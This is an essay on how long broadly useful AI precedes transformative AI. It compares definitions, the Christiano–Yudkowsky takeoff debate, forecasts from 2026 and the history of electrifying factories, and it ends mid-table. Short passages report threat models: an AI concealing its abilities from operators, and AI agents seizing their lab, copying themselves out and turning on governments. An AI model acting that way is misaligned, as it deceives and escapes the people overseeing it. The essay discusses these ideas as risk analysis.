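# How Long Before Transformative AI Do Broadly Useful AI Systems Arrive?

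## What the gap is and how to fix its two ends

Transformative AI usually means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Broadly useful intermediate systems are commercially valuable across many kinds of work but not yet transformative. The gap is the time from the arrival of these systems to the arrival of transformative AI. Some people who study the question expect it to last months, and others expect decades. They disagree partly about how fast AI will improve and partly, often without noticing, about where the gap begins and ends.

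Much of the writing on the subject is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a long attempt to model that period, gives several reasons to care how long it lasts. A slow takeoff leaves more time between the first clear evidence that AI is dangerous and the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how the AI transition turns out. It also gives safety researchers longer to work with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, which is when Davidson expects their work to be most useful. AI progress has more time to spread, so a single company or country is less likely to end up far ahead. The drawback is that a final system of a given difficulty arrives earlier in a slow takeoff, because the useful systems along the way speed up the research.

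The length of the gap also determines how much anyone can learn from the economy before transformative AI arrives. If useful AI comes ten years earlier, revenue, output and employment figures have time to change, and governments have time to pass laws and see whether they work. If it comes six months earlier, AI might be able to decide outcomes by itself before a statistics office has published one quarter of informative data.

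AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that arguments about AI risk are really about this gap. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she observes that many people who are relaxed about the risk now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can do) within a few years, but expect it to take a very long time to change the physical world. If a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on the others. If AI made research only modestly faster, the same lead would give that country a small technological advantage.

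### Three delays

Three delays separate the arrival of useful AI systems from economic statistics that show the world has changed. The first is the capability delay, the time it takes to get from useful systems to ones that could transform the world if people used them fully. Its length depends on research, computing power and money. The second is the time companies take to find out what a system is good for, buy it and reorganise work around it. The third is the time it takes for scattered improvements inside firms to add up to enough to show up in national accounts.

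Economists have terms for parts of this gap. The adoption lag is the time from a technology's first practical use to its use by a stated share of firms or people. The productivity lag is the time from first practical use to a visible rise in measured productivity. Both lags start at first practical use, so adding them together counts some years twice.

The three delays already differ in length. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. These are executives' impressions of their own companies, and a survey first published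 in February 2026 can reflect little of what the newest systems do. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis from June, similarly found that AI use is growing rapidly, that most firms use it lightly or not at all, and that effects on jobs and aggregate productivity look small so far. In November economists were still telling Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that use is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

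None of this measures capability. If a model could do half of an accountant's work but the accountant uses it for only ninety minutes a week, its effect on the output figures looks much like that of a model that can do very little.

Carollo and colleagues nevertheless see signs that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take that comparison as a reason to expect a long wait. They argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that even AGI would not shock the economy, because a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it, which takes decades.

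Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, and thinks that impact probably matters more but is harder to forecast. Capabilities could advance quickly while regulations and safety concerns take decades to ease, which would make the takeoff in impact slow. Impact could also go suddenly from almost none to total if regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until an AI system with its own goals takes power by force. The capability delay would then be the only one people experienced. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, adds that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about transformative AI if it comes as agents that act on their own motives. The pace would then depend on the agents' goals and capabilities.

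An outcome can also become inevitable well before its effects are felt. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, suggested that the industrial revolution's eventual effect may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of it was still to come. Someone judging by living standards in 1810 would have seen little sign of the industrial revolution and drawn the wrong conclusion. The "arrival" of transformative AI could similarly mean the year the capability exists, the year people use it widely, the year its consequences become unavoidable, or the year those consequences become visible.

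### What counts as transformative

The comparison with past revolutions owes its currency to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a good deal of research on AI risk. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a great deal to judgment and offered a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

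- It could do everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

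The surveillance and science items both repeat the phrase that needed explaining, and people can apply them with confidence only in hindsight. The jobs item is much firmer, but it concerns capability rather than use. AI that *could* do most jobs satisfies it on the day the system exists, while the original definition requires the transition to happen. If adoption is slow, decades could separate the two dates, and Karnofsky did say that neither definition strictly implies the other. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, uses a similar-sounding threshold with yet another meaning, which requires AI to transform society by *replacing* humans in at least 50% of economically useful work.

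Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI imagined far too small a transition, perhaps because consultants and politicians talk so freely about a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any other on the charts, including those from the Black Death and both world wars.

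In a later forecast for the same foundation, Cotra defined transformative AI numerically, by analogy with an earlier acceleration. World economic growth rose tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. Transformative AI is software that would cause another tenfold increase, from today's 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. At 20% a year, the world economy doubles in just under four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Most economists regard even 6% growth as implausible this century.

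Using acceleration rather than the amount of growth as the measure matters because, by amount, the age of electricity and computers has already surpassed the industrial revolution, and existing software could be credited with part of that growth. Davidson counts five doublings of world output since 1913, a thirty-two-fold increase, whereas one doubling took 83 years at the 1820–1870 pace.

Cotra's definition is the most exact of these, but it still has weaknesses. The condition about profitable use makes it a claim about potential, and nobody can observe how fast the economy would grow under full use of a technology that most firms barely use. Growth might also accelerate for several reasons at once, with no clear way to tell how much software contributed. Finally, the definition excludes some futures that most people would call transformed, such as one in which a government uses AI to make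 its rule permanent while the economy grows at 1% a year.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the term "transformative AI" covered too many things and split it into three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed war. Plain transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI changes the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

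These levels are useful, but their labels can mislead. Karnofsky and Cotra use "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *radically* transformative. The latter's plain "transformative AI", a technology on the scale of electricity, may well be a broadly useful intermediate system, so a forecast for it could be a forecast for the *start* of the gap. The boundaries between levels are also subjective, since they depend on what counts as an important aspect of life or a radical change in a measure. Each level requires only the potential for such change, so a technology could qualify decades before the change came, or even if it never came.

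### Choosing a start and an end

The easiest start date to defend is November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Nobody disputes the date, and it is when the general public began to use a language model for all sorts of tasks. The release is weaker evidence of commercial value, because the first version was a free research preview.

Late 2025 is a better candidate by that measure, at least for programming. Around then coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs over many steps, became good enough for programmers to give them whole jobs. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running log of new models, wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, where small improvements suddenly made many harder coding problems solvable. In February Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work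 before December and basically work since". Fowler (2026) dated the change to November in *November Inflection*, and described writing a last line of code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming. The one-month difference hardly matters, but all three are programmers describing programming, and the definition of an intermediate system requires value across many kinds of work.

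Davidson avoids that problem by starting the gap when AI can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that an organisation could make the necessary changes profitably, and within a year if it made them a priority. This threshold has a fairly exact meaning, but it has no date because, as Davidson says, most quantities of this kind aren't straightforward to measure. Starting the gap at ChatGPT's release would give it a date but a less exact meaning.

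The ends differ more. Davidson's end is AI that can readily do virtually all cognitive tasks, including the thinking part of manual jobs, such as a plumber's decisions about what to do next. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a similar concept called "top-expert-dominating AI", which would beat top human experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work. The group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gave a 35–65% chance that such AI arrives before 2028.

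They thought an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, was likely in 2027. A lab reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance for 2027 slightly under 50%. Mowshowitz also expects the broader capabilities to follow quickly once AI can build better AI, which is the main argument for placing the end of the gap at this milestone. The argument against is that a superhuman AI researcher could exist without having changed anything outside the lab that owns it.

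The most demanding marker is a year in which world output doubles, which is also where Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff ends. Such a year would leave no doubt that the world had changed, but this bar is much higher than Cotra's 20–30% growth and could be met long after the capability arrives. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials of a house. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

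| Point | Serves as | What it tracks | Date or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | Start | Public access | November 2022 |
| Coding agents that work | Start | Capability in one trade | November or December 2025 |
| AI readily does 20% of cognitive tasks | Start | Capability across the economy | No measured date |
| Superhuman AI researcher | End | Capability inside AI labs | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues); under 50% for 2027 (Mowshowitz) |
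| AI readily does all cognitive tasks | End | Capability across the economy | 35–65% before 2028 for the similar top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland and colleagues) |
| World output doubles in a year | End | Effects, as statistics show them | No agreed forecast |

We can see how much the choice matters by using the same invented history throughout. Suppose AI passed the 20% mark in November 2026, a superhuman AI researcher appears in November 2027, AI can do all cognitive tasks in November 2028, and the first year of doubled output ends in November 2036. These dates are for illustrating the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

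| Gap in years, from … to … | Superhuman AI researcher (2027) | All cognitive tasks (2028) | Output doubles in a year (2036) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Coding agents (2025) | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 20% of cognitive tasks (2026) | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Two people can agree on every event, yet one can say the gap lasts a year and the other fourteen, because they choose different starts and ends. In this history, the choice of end changes the answer by nine years and the choice of start by four. If AI spread through the economy faster, the figures in the right-hand column would be closer to the others, and the choice of start would matter relatively more.

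The best pair of milestones depends on the question. For estimating how much warning governments will get, a doubling of output is too late an endpoint, because the point of no return may come years earlier. For planning around unemployment or tax revenue, the relevant measure is how much AI is used, so a superhuman AI researcher inside one company is at most an early sign. Helen Toner recommends choosing a milestone for what it would lead to, such as fully automated AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses a self-sufficient AI population as such a milestone. This means AI systems that, with their robots, chip factories and power plants, could keep copying themselves if every human died. Misaligned AI would need to reach that point before it could kill everyone without destroying itself. Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within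 five years and probably will within ten.

### Where comparisons go wrong

The most common mistake is to move one end of the gap after the fact. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the writer Dean Ball suggested that it was basically AGI. Cotra disagreed because people can do useful things it could not, such as running a profitable vending machine, but added that the term "practically begs to be watered down". If AGI marks the end of the gap, declaring that it has arrived closes the gap when the world has barely changed. A weaker definition also makes takeoff look longer if AGI is used as its starting point. Cotra thinks this is happening, because the people who expect AGI soonest tend to use the weakest definitions.

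In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which helps explain why this gets worse with time. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to climb into the cloud, but once there is mist around them they cannot agree on whether they are inside. The start of the gap can drift in the same way, since every new generation of models makes the last one seem much less capable. The remedy is to write down the milestone, and the evidence that would settle whether it has been reached, before the date arrives.

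Even careful forecasts are hard to compare when they have different ends. Ord cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Dwarkesh Patel gives 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Some of the spread between 2026 and 2045 is real disagreement, and some arises because the four are forecasting different things.

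Forecasts can also assume different conditions. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted that its forecasters had not been consistent about this before. Ord attaches no such condition. Taking a start date from one forecaster and an end date from another can easily produce a gap that neither believes in.

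People also confuse what AI could do with what it is used for. They treat a high test score as a prediction of layoffs next year, or flat productivity as proof that the models are no good. Being able to perform a task also differs from being able to automate it across the economy. Davidson imagines an AI system that can perform half of all cognitive tasks, but in a world with only enough computing power to run one copy, so it could replace almost nobody. Automating half of cognitive work requires enough copies to match everything people now produce in those tasks. An estimate of when AI could do that therefore depends on the number of available chips, even before considering whether firms would buy it.

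## Deciding whether a long useful stage must come first

People already pay for AI and use it at work, so some useful stage comes before transformative AI. People disagree about how long that stage lasts, and whether AI remakes the economy during it or only afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson debated the question on a blog in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades, much as industrialisation did. Yudkowsky thought the process could take from a few hours to a few years.

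According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson's side of the argument was later taken up by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a standard way to train chatbots on human feedback. Christiano set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a chat channel, and the two then argued about it directly.

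### Why weaker AI should come first

Christiano argues that before any company could build AI powerful enough to take over the world, somebody would already have built something slightly worse. A worse version is easier to build, so it becomes possible sooner. It would also be extremely valuable, so somebody would pay for it as soon as it was possible. The weaker system would therefore have changed the world by the time the stronger one arrived.

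He also made this argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough money to train AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train AI that could merely transform it, because the company would have made enormous profits for those six months. The same reasoning applies to war, since a rival could have spent less, sooner, and gained a large enough military advantage to seize the company's lead.

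Christiano concluded that AI able to make the world economy grow by 50% a year would come before AI able to make it grow by 100% a year, probably by years rather than months or decades. Cotra defines transformative AI by growth of only 20–30% a year, so on that definition Christiano's interval begins after transformative AI has arrived. By the same reasoning, something weaker should come before AI that produces 20% growth, but his estimate of "years" was for the interval between 50% and 100%.

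To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. It now takes around 25 years to double. He calls his view "slow takeoff", but it is slow only compared with a fast takeoff, and he expects it to include an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

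History mostly supports Christiano. Technologies tend to have cruder predecessors that already did part of the job, and he names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, offers a way to measure such exceptions by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The group found that large jumps are extremely rare across technologies, and it found no convincing argument that AI is more prone to them, though it considers the question open.

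Even if progress is smooth, the useful stage could be short. An example in Astral Codex Ten has an AI whose ability triples every year. In the year its score rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper about it in a third-tier journal, and in the year it rises from 66 to 200, it transforms society. If AI becomes useful at a score of U and transformative at a score of T, the useful stage lasts log(T/U) ÷ log 3 years. With T at 200, the same curve gives a useful stage of about one year if AI first becomes useful at 66, and about four years if it first becomes useful at 2.5. Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect the weaker system first, but the length of the useful stage depends on how wide the useful range is and how fast AI crosses it.

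### Thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions of transformative AI come first, but thinks they may come too late or do too little to matter. One of his examples is the first nuclear pile. He says physicists had an almost critical pile only an hour before they had a critical one.

A small improvement to a nuclear pile can matter so much because its effect compounds. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes 0.999 further splits on average, the reaction is about 22,000 times weaker after ten thousand rounds. If each split causes 1.001, only 0.2% more, the reaction is about 22,000 times stronger. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could behave similarly. In his view, AI that was mediocre at self-improvement would still come before AI that was great at it, but perhaps only a month before, or an hour.

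Christiano replied that people are already improving AI, at a speed we can estimate. As AI gets better at this work, it adds to their progress, and it overtakes them when it can improve AI about as fast as they can. That would happen while AI's ability was doubling about every year, not every few weeks, so he asked why AI should overtake people only once it doubles its ability every ten seconds. This seems to me the best answer to the comparison with a nuclear pile, which is driven only by its own reaction.

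His version still ends quickly. He suggested that once AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on, which adds up to one year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). He also accepted that a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot, and then one day start.

Yudkowsky's other examples are inventions that either work or don't. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was an aircraft that flew 80% slower. No cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was far better than earlier programs. Christiano answers that leaps are easiest where nobody has spent much, and DeepMind put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had been working on.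 By the time AI is close to transforming the world, he expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in it and found most of the cheap improvements. That makes a leap less likely, though heavy spending can't rule out a new method that works much better than existing ones.

Human evolution was the example they argued about most. Astral Codex Ten notes that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimps and the step from chimps to humans each involved roughly a fourfold increase in neurons. The first made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics, spaceships and nuclear bombs. About seven million years separate chimps from humans, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. That figure isn't a serious forecast, but it shows why the example is awkward for someone who expects years of intermediate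 systems.

Christiano replied that evolution hadn't selected chimps for science or technology, so a small change could greatly increase their ability in those areas. AI companies, however, are trying to make their systems useful, and would make any simple change that made a product ten times better. Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting intelligence happened to generalise. If a similarly general intelligence exists for AI, developers could find it just as abruptly. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the chimp example should not carry much weight. That seems right, because companies have strong incentives to develop the abilities they can measure and sell, so surprises are more likely in abilities that nobody is training for directly.

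### Slow institutions and an ordinary-looking world

Christiano's argument also requires the weaker AI to change the world, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would let it. He said that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy accounts for the rest of the wait. He also argued that governments could raise output enormously by opening borders and allowing more houses but don't, and that they would forbid AI to build houses too. He has suggested, apparently in earnest, that the world could end before self-driving cars go on sale to ordinary people, because the cars need regulators' approval and AI could kill people without it.

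In his essay, Christiano expected intermediate systems to take an intermediate time to deploy, because today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast. Yudkowsky thinks most of the delay comes from regulation and institutional inertia, and that these will keep slowing deployment until AI is capable enough to get around them, then stop mattering all at once.

An AI system might also hide what it can do. If it can conceal only 95% of its plans, it has good reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it otherwise, but that reason disappears once it can conceal everything. A small gain in ability could therefore change its behaviour completely, after a period in which AI looked weaker and less disruptive than it was.

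Together, these points imply that output would hardly change. In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to grow at something like 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. For output to double in four years, AI would have to be good enough to double the economy but take more than four years to lead to superintelligence, companies would have to exploit it quickly, and regulators would have to let them. Each requirement makes a four-year doubling less likely.

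The two also disagreed about how people would react. Christiano wrote that by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, crazy things would already be happening and everyone would probably be freaking out. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had their own doses. Christiano's examples of things getting crazy were Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chipmakers expanding so fast that they bid up the price of everything they use. Yudkowsky could imagine some of that spending, but didn't expect it to cause much wider growth.

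He also doubted that a useful stage would save anyone. His response to a scenario in which early AI doubled the economy in four years before a later AI ended the world was "So what. Everyone still dies." A longer gap helps only if people use the extra time.

### What has happened since

Christiano's forecast about programming was good. In 2021 OpenAI had just released Codex, an early coding model, which he thought was not yet useful. He expected a succession of bad coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would greatly speed up programming before AI became overwhelming. Yudkowsky expected jumps in ability and imitators from other companies. Coding assistants improved gradually over several years, and by late 2025 coding agents could do whole jobs.

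But programmers such as Karpathy and Willison experienced the last step as a jump, because smooth progress looks sudden when a task requires a threshold level of ability. Christiano can cite the steady improvement in the models, and Yudkowsky can cite the sudden change in what people could use them for.

The existence of broadly useful AI counts most against a version of Yudkowsky's view in which AI is nearly useless, as a chimp is, until someone discovers the missing ingredient. On that view, we would have only toys and narrow specialists for decades, and today's systems are clearly more than that. But Yudkowsky allowed for such systems in 2021, when he said that people might build less general systems first and that these might be around for a few years. He added that if GPT-3, a language model from 2020, counted as one, that period had already begun.

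The economy looks more like Yudkowsky's picture. World output is still growing at 2–3% a year, far below the roughly 19% a year that a four-year doubling requires, and Carollo and colleagues found only small effects on aggregate productivity. This alone doesn't refute Christiano, who predicted that output would double in four years before it doubled in one, but not when either would happen. There is plenty of time for a four-year doubling if AI that could double output in a year is still two decades away, but almost none if it is two years away. The lack of faster growth so far is therefore much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky if you expect superintelligence soon.

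| Observation | On Christiano's view | On Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of workers find AI useful | Required | Allowed |
| Coding assistants improve for years before AI is overwhelming | Predicted | Allowed |
| World output grows at its usual pace | Allowed while overwhelming AI is years away | Expected until the end |
| World output doubles over four years, before any one-year doubling | Expected | Very unlikely |
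| A lab builds overwhelming AI while output still looks ordinary | Strong evidence against | Expected |

Only the events in the last two rows would clearly separate the views, and neither has happened. Rising AI revenue wouldn't settle much, although Christiano expected it to become enormous before growth exploded. If Yudkowsky is right, waiting for better evidence won't help, because the observation that proves it would come too late to be useful.

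### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could be very close. He gave three public talks in Toronto on 9–11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. He said much of the risk was more than a year away, but that the past three to six months had been extremely alarming to people following the field closely.

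Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, published a long interview with him the following week. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. His numbers cover different events, periods and conditions:

| Event | Period | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One year | Development does not slow | About one in three |
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
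| AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much | Significantly more than 10% |
| AI takeover | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

We can't divide 10% by one third to get a 30% risk of takeover from superintelligence, because the one-in-three figure is conditional on nobody slowing down and the 10% figure is not. The one-in-three figure is also unrelated to his earlier one-in-three estimate for a fast takeoff, which was about the shape of the transition, not its date.

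Christiano worries about a mechanism familiar from 2021. Companies are automating more and more of AI development, which increases both the amount and the quality of the work that goes into the next system. He said it was urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or twelve months away. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that made it, copies itself out, and spreads through the internet's infrastructure before turning on the government. Häggström also notes that Christiano was careful to stress that the timing is highly uncertain.

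He wants the labs to pause their work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports him saying "they should stop that right now". Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence midway through its development, and the labs would have to keep going even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

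Other people who expect rapid progress are a little less alarmed about the coming year. Mowshowitz thinks it is realistic but unlikely that humanity passes the point of no return in 2027, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default.

Christiano has clearly revised his view of how urgent the risk is. He told Patel that a hypothetical future risk had become a severe one over the next six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) comments in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, timing aside, Christiano's account is remarkably close to one he might have given in 2016. None of the November statements above withdraws the claim that weaker AI comes first, and none mentions the four-year doubling.

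They are hard to reconcile with that doubling. A four-year period of very fast growth that began in January 2027 would last until the end of 2030. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, the prediction can come true only if years then pass before output doubles in a single year, perhaps because factories are slow to build or governments hold superintelligence back. Christiano also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be beyond human control, in which case AI would not need to spread through the economy before becoming dangerous. He doubts that the labs' own oversight is mature enough to detect when things start to go badly wrong, whereas in 2018 he expected the whole world to have noticed by then.

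If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, the useful stage will have lasted about five years counting from ChatGPT, or two counting from working coding agents. Christiano would have been right that weaker AI comes first. Unless growth takes off within months, he would have been wrong that weaker AI transforms the economy before stronger AI arrives.

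## Taking a base rate from steam, electricity and computers

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how AI itself would develop. Another approach is to start with how long earlier general-purpose technologies took to change an economy, use that as a base rate, and then consider what is different this time. People most often quote forty years, the figure for electricity.

Anyone who measures such a lag has to pick a technology, a start date, a threshold of use that marks the end of the adoption lag, and an economic outcome that marks the end of the productivity lag. As with the gap itself, different choices can give answers decades apart.

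### Electricity in American factories

The forty years come from the economic historian Paul David. In *Computer And Dynamo*, David (1989) tried to explain why computers had spread through American business without much visible benefit to productivity. He argued that it was too soon to expect one. In a passage from the paper's better-known short version of 1990, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, he pointed out that an observer in 1900 was as far in time from Edison's first power stations as his own readers were from Intel's first microprocessor.

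That observer would have seen little use of electricity. Edison's Pearl Street station in New York had started selling power in 1882, but in 1899, by David's figures, only about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

Motors then spread quickly. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts their share of factory power at 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts it at just over 50% in 1919, 37 years after Pearl Street opened. People round that gap up to forty years.

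Productivity grew quickly only after that halfway point. David and Wright measured total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. In the figures Devine used, output per hour worked rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% over the next ten years. In that second decade, factory output rose by 64% while hours worked fell by 5%.

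The improvement was also widespread. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. A handful of unrelated inventions would probably have helped a few industries a lot without affecting the rest.

### Why factories took so long

Before electricity, a factory usually ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down, the whole factory stopped.

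The first factories to electrify kept nearly all of this. They replaced the steam engine with a motor that turned the same shafts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Owners could not save much this way because energy usually made up only 0.5–3% of the cost of production, according to Devine.

During the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a much shorter shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, typically reduced coal use by 20–25%. It also let manufacturers put related machines together in one shop and shut down a department that had no work.

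The big gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand under a shaft, so factories could arrange them in the order that materials moved through them. Buildings could have a single storey, and they could be lighter because their roofs carried no shafting. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

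So some engineers knew of these benefits about twenty years before the benefits showed up in national figures. David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. The owner of an old mill had already paid for the building, engine and shafts, and now paid only to run them. A new electric factory had to save enough on running costs to cover its own construction. For many owners it wouldn't have, even if it would have been the obvious choice on an empty plot of land. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

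Engineers also had a lot to learn. In the 1890s most of them advised against separate motors (unit drive) for all but the largest machines, because separate motors needed five to seven times as much total capacity as one motor shared by a group (group drive). The shared motor could be smaller because the machines rarely all needed full power at once. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to replace group drive for large tools, but group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

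The supply of electricity was another obstacle. In the first decade of the twentieth century, 60–70% of factory motor capacity ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves. Buying electricity became much more attractive after 1914–1917, when regional utilities with large power stations brought down the real price.

The surge had other causes besides electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers more reason to economise on labour, and David and Wright think the new factories and the new labour market reinforced each other. Investment was also high, so there were more new buildings where firms could try unit drive.

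British factories electrified later than American ones but faster, and had about caught up by the end of the 1930s. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–1937, a much smaller acceleration than in America. Electrification seems to be a better guide to when productivity growth will speed up than to how much.

Better evidence about individual factories would help, but most of it no longer exists. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) had to use state reports from North Carolina because the original records of the national manufacturing census had been destroyed.

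### Moving the dates

Sources use different start dates for electricity. David used 1881 for the first central stations. Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London that year, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* uses 4 September 1882, when Pearl Street began to supply customers. This one-year difference hardly matters, but other differences in start dates do.

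Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the start of the electrical era to 1894, about when the first hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls opened. They also chose that year because, by their estimate, electricity then supplied about 1% of the power in the median manufacturing industry. Applying the same 1% standard to computers gave them a start date of 1971, the year of Intel's 4004 chip.

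The table gives the years from each possible start to each level of use in American factories.

| Start date | 25% of factory power (1909) | Just over 50% (1919) | About 78% (1929) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's light bulb, 1879 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
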